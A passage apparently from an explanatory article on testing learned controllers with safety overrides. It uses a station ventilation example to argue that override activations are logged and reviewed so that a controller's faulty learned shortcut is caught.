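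Good results with an override on are therefore weak evidence of what the controller itself has learned. In *FAITH* (2026), a study of learned safety filters, a controller with a filter had a safety rate of 99.98% in one simulated task, and a controller without a filter had a rate of 21.53% in a different task. To find out what a controller has learned, engineers have to test it with the override off, in a simulator or on a copy that isn't connected to the fans.

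Anyone testing an override should also count how often it acts. *Learning When to Act* (2026) calls its override a "hard safety floor", but in one version of its pendulum task the override acted on 80.6% of steps. The backup was controlling the pendulum most of the time, which someone watching only the pendulum might not have noticed.

In the station, an override can delay the discovery of the shortcut. If the clock stops, the controller leaves the fans slow in every rush hour, but the override speeds them up before anyone feels ill, so the air-quality report looks acceptable and nobody complains. Suppose the clock and the sensor each fail once in ten years on average, and staff repair a failed sensor within a day. If they also review the override's activations and repair the clock within a day, the clock and the sensor will almost never be broken at the same time. If nobody reviews the activations,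 the clock stays broken until the sensor fails too, on average about 20 years after installation.

Whenever the override activates, the system should therefore send an alert and record the clock reading, crowd count, carbon dioxide level and controller's command. After a few rush hours, the engineers would see that the override kept activating when the platform was full but the clock showed a quiet hour. They could then add those records to the training data, with the correct fan speeds.
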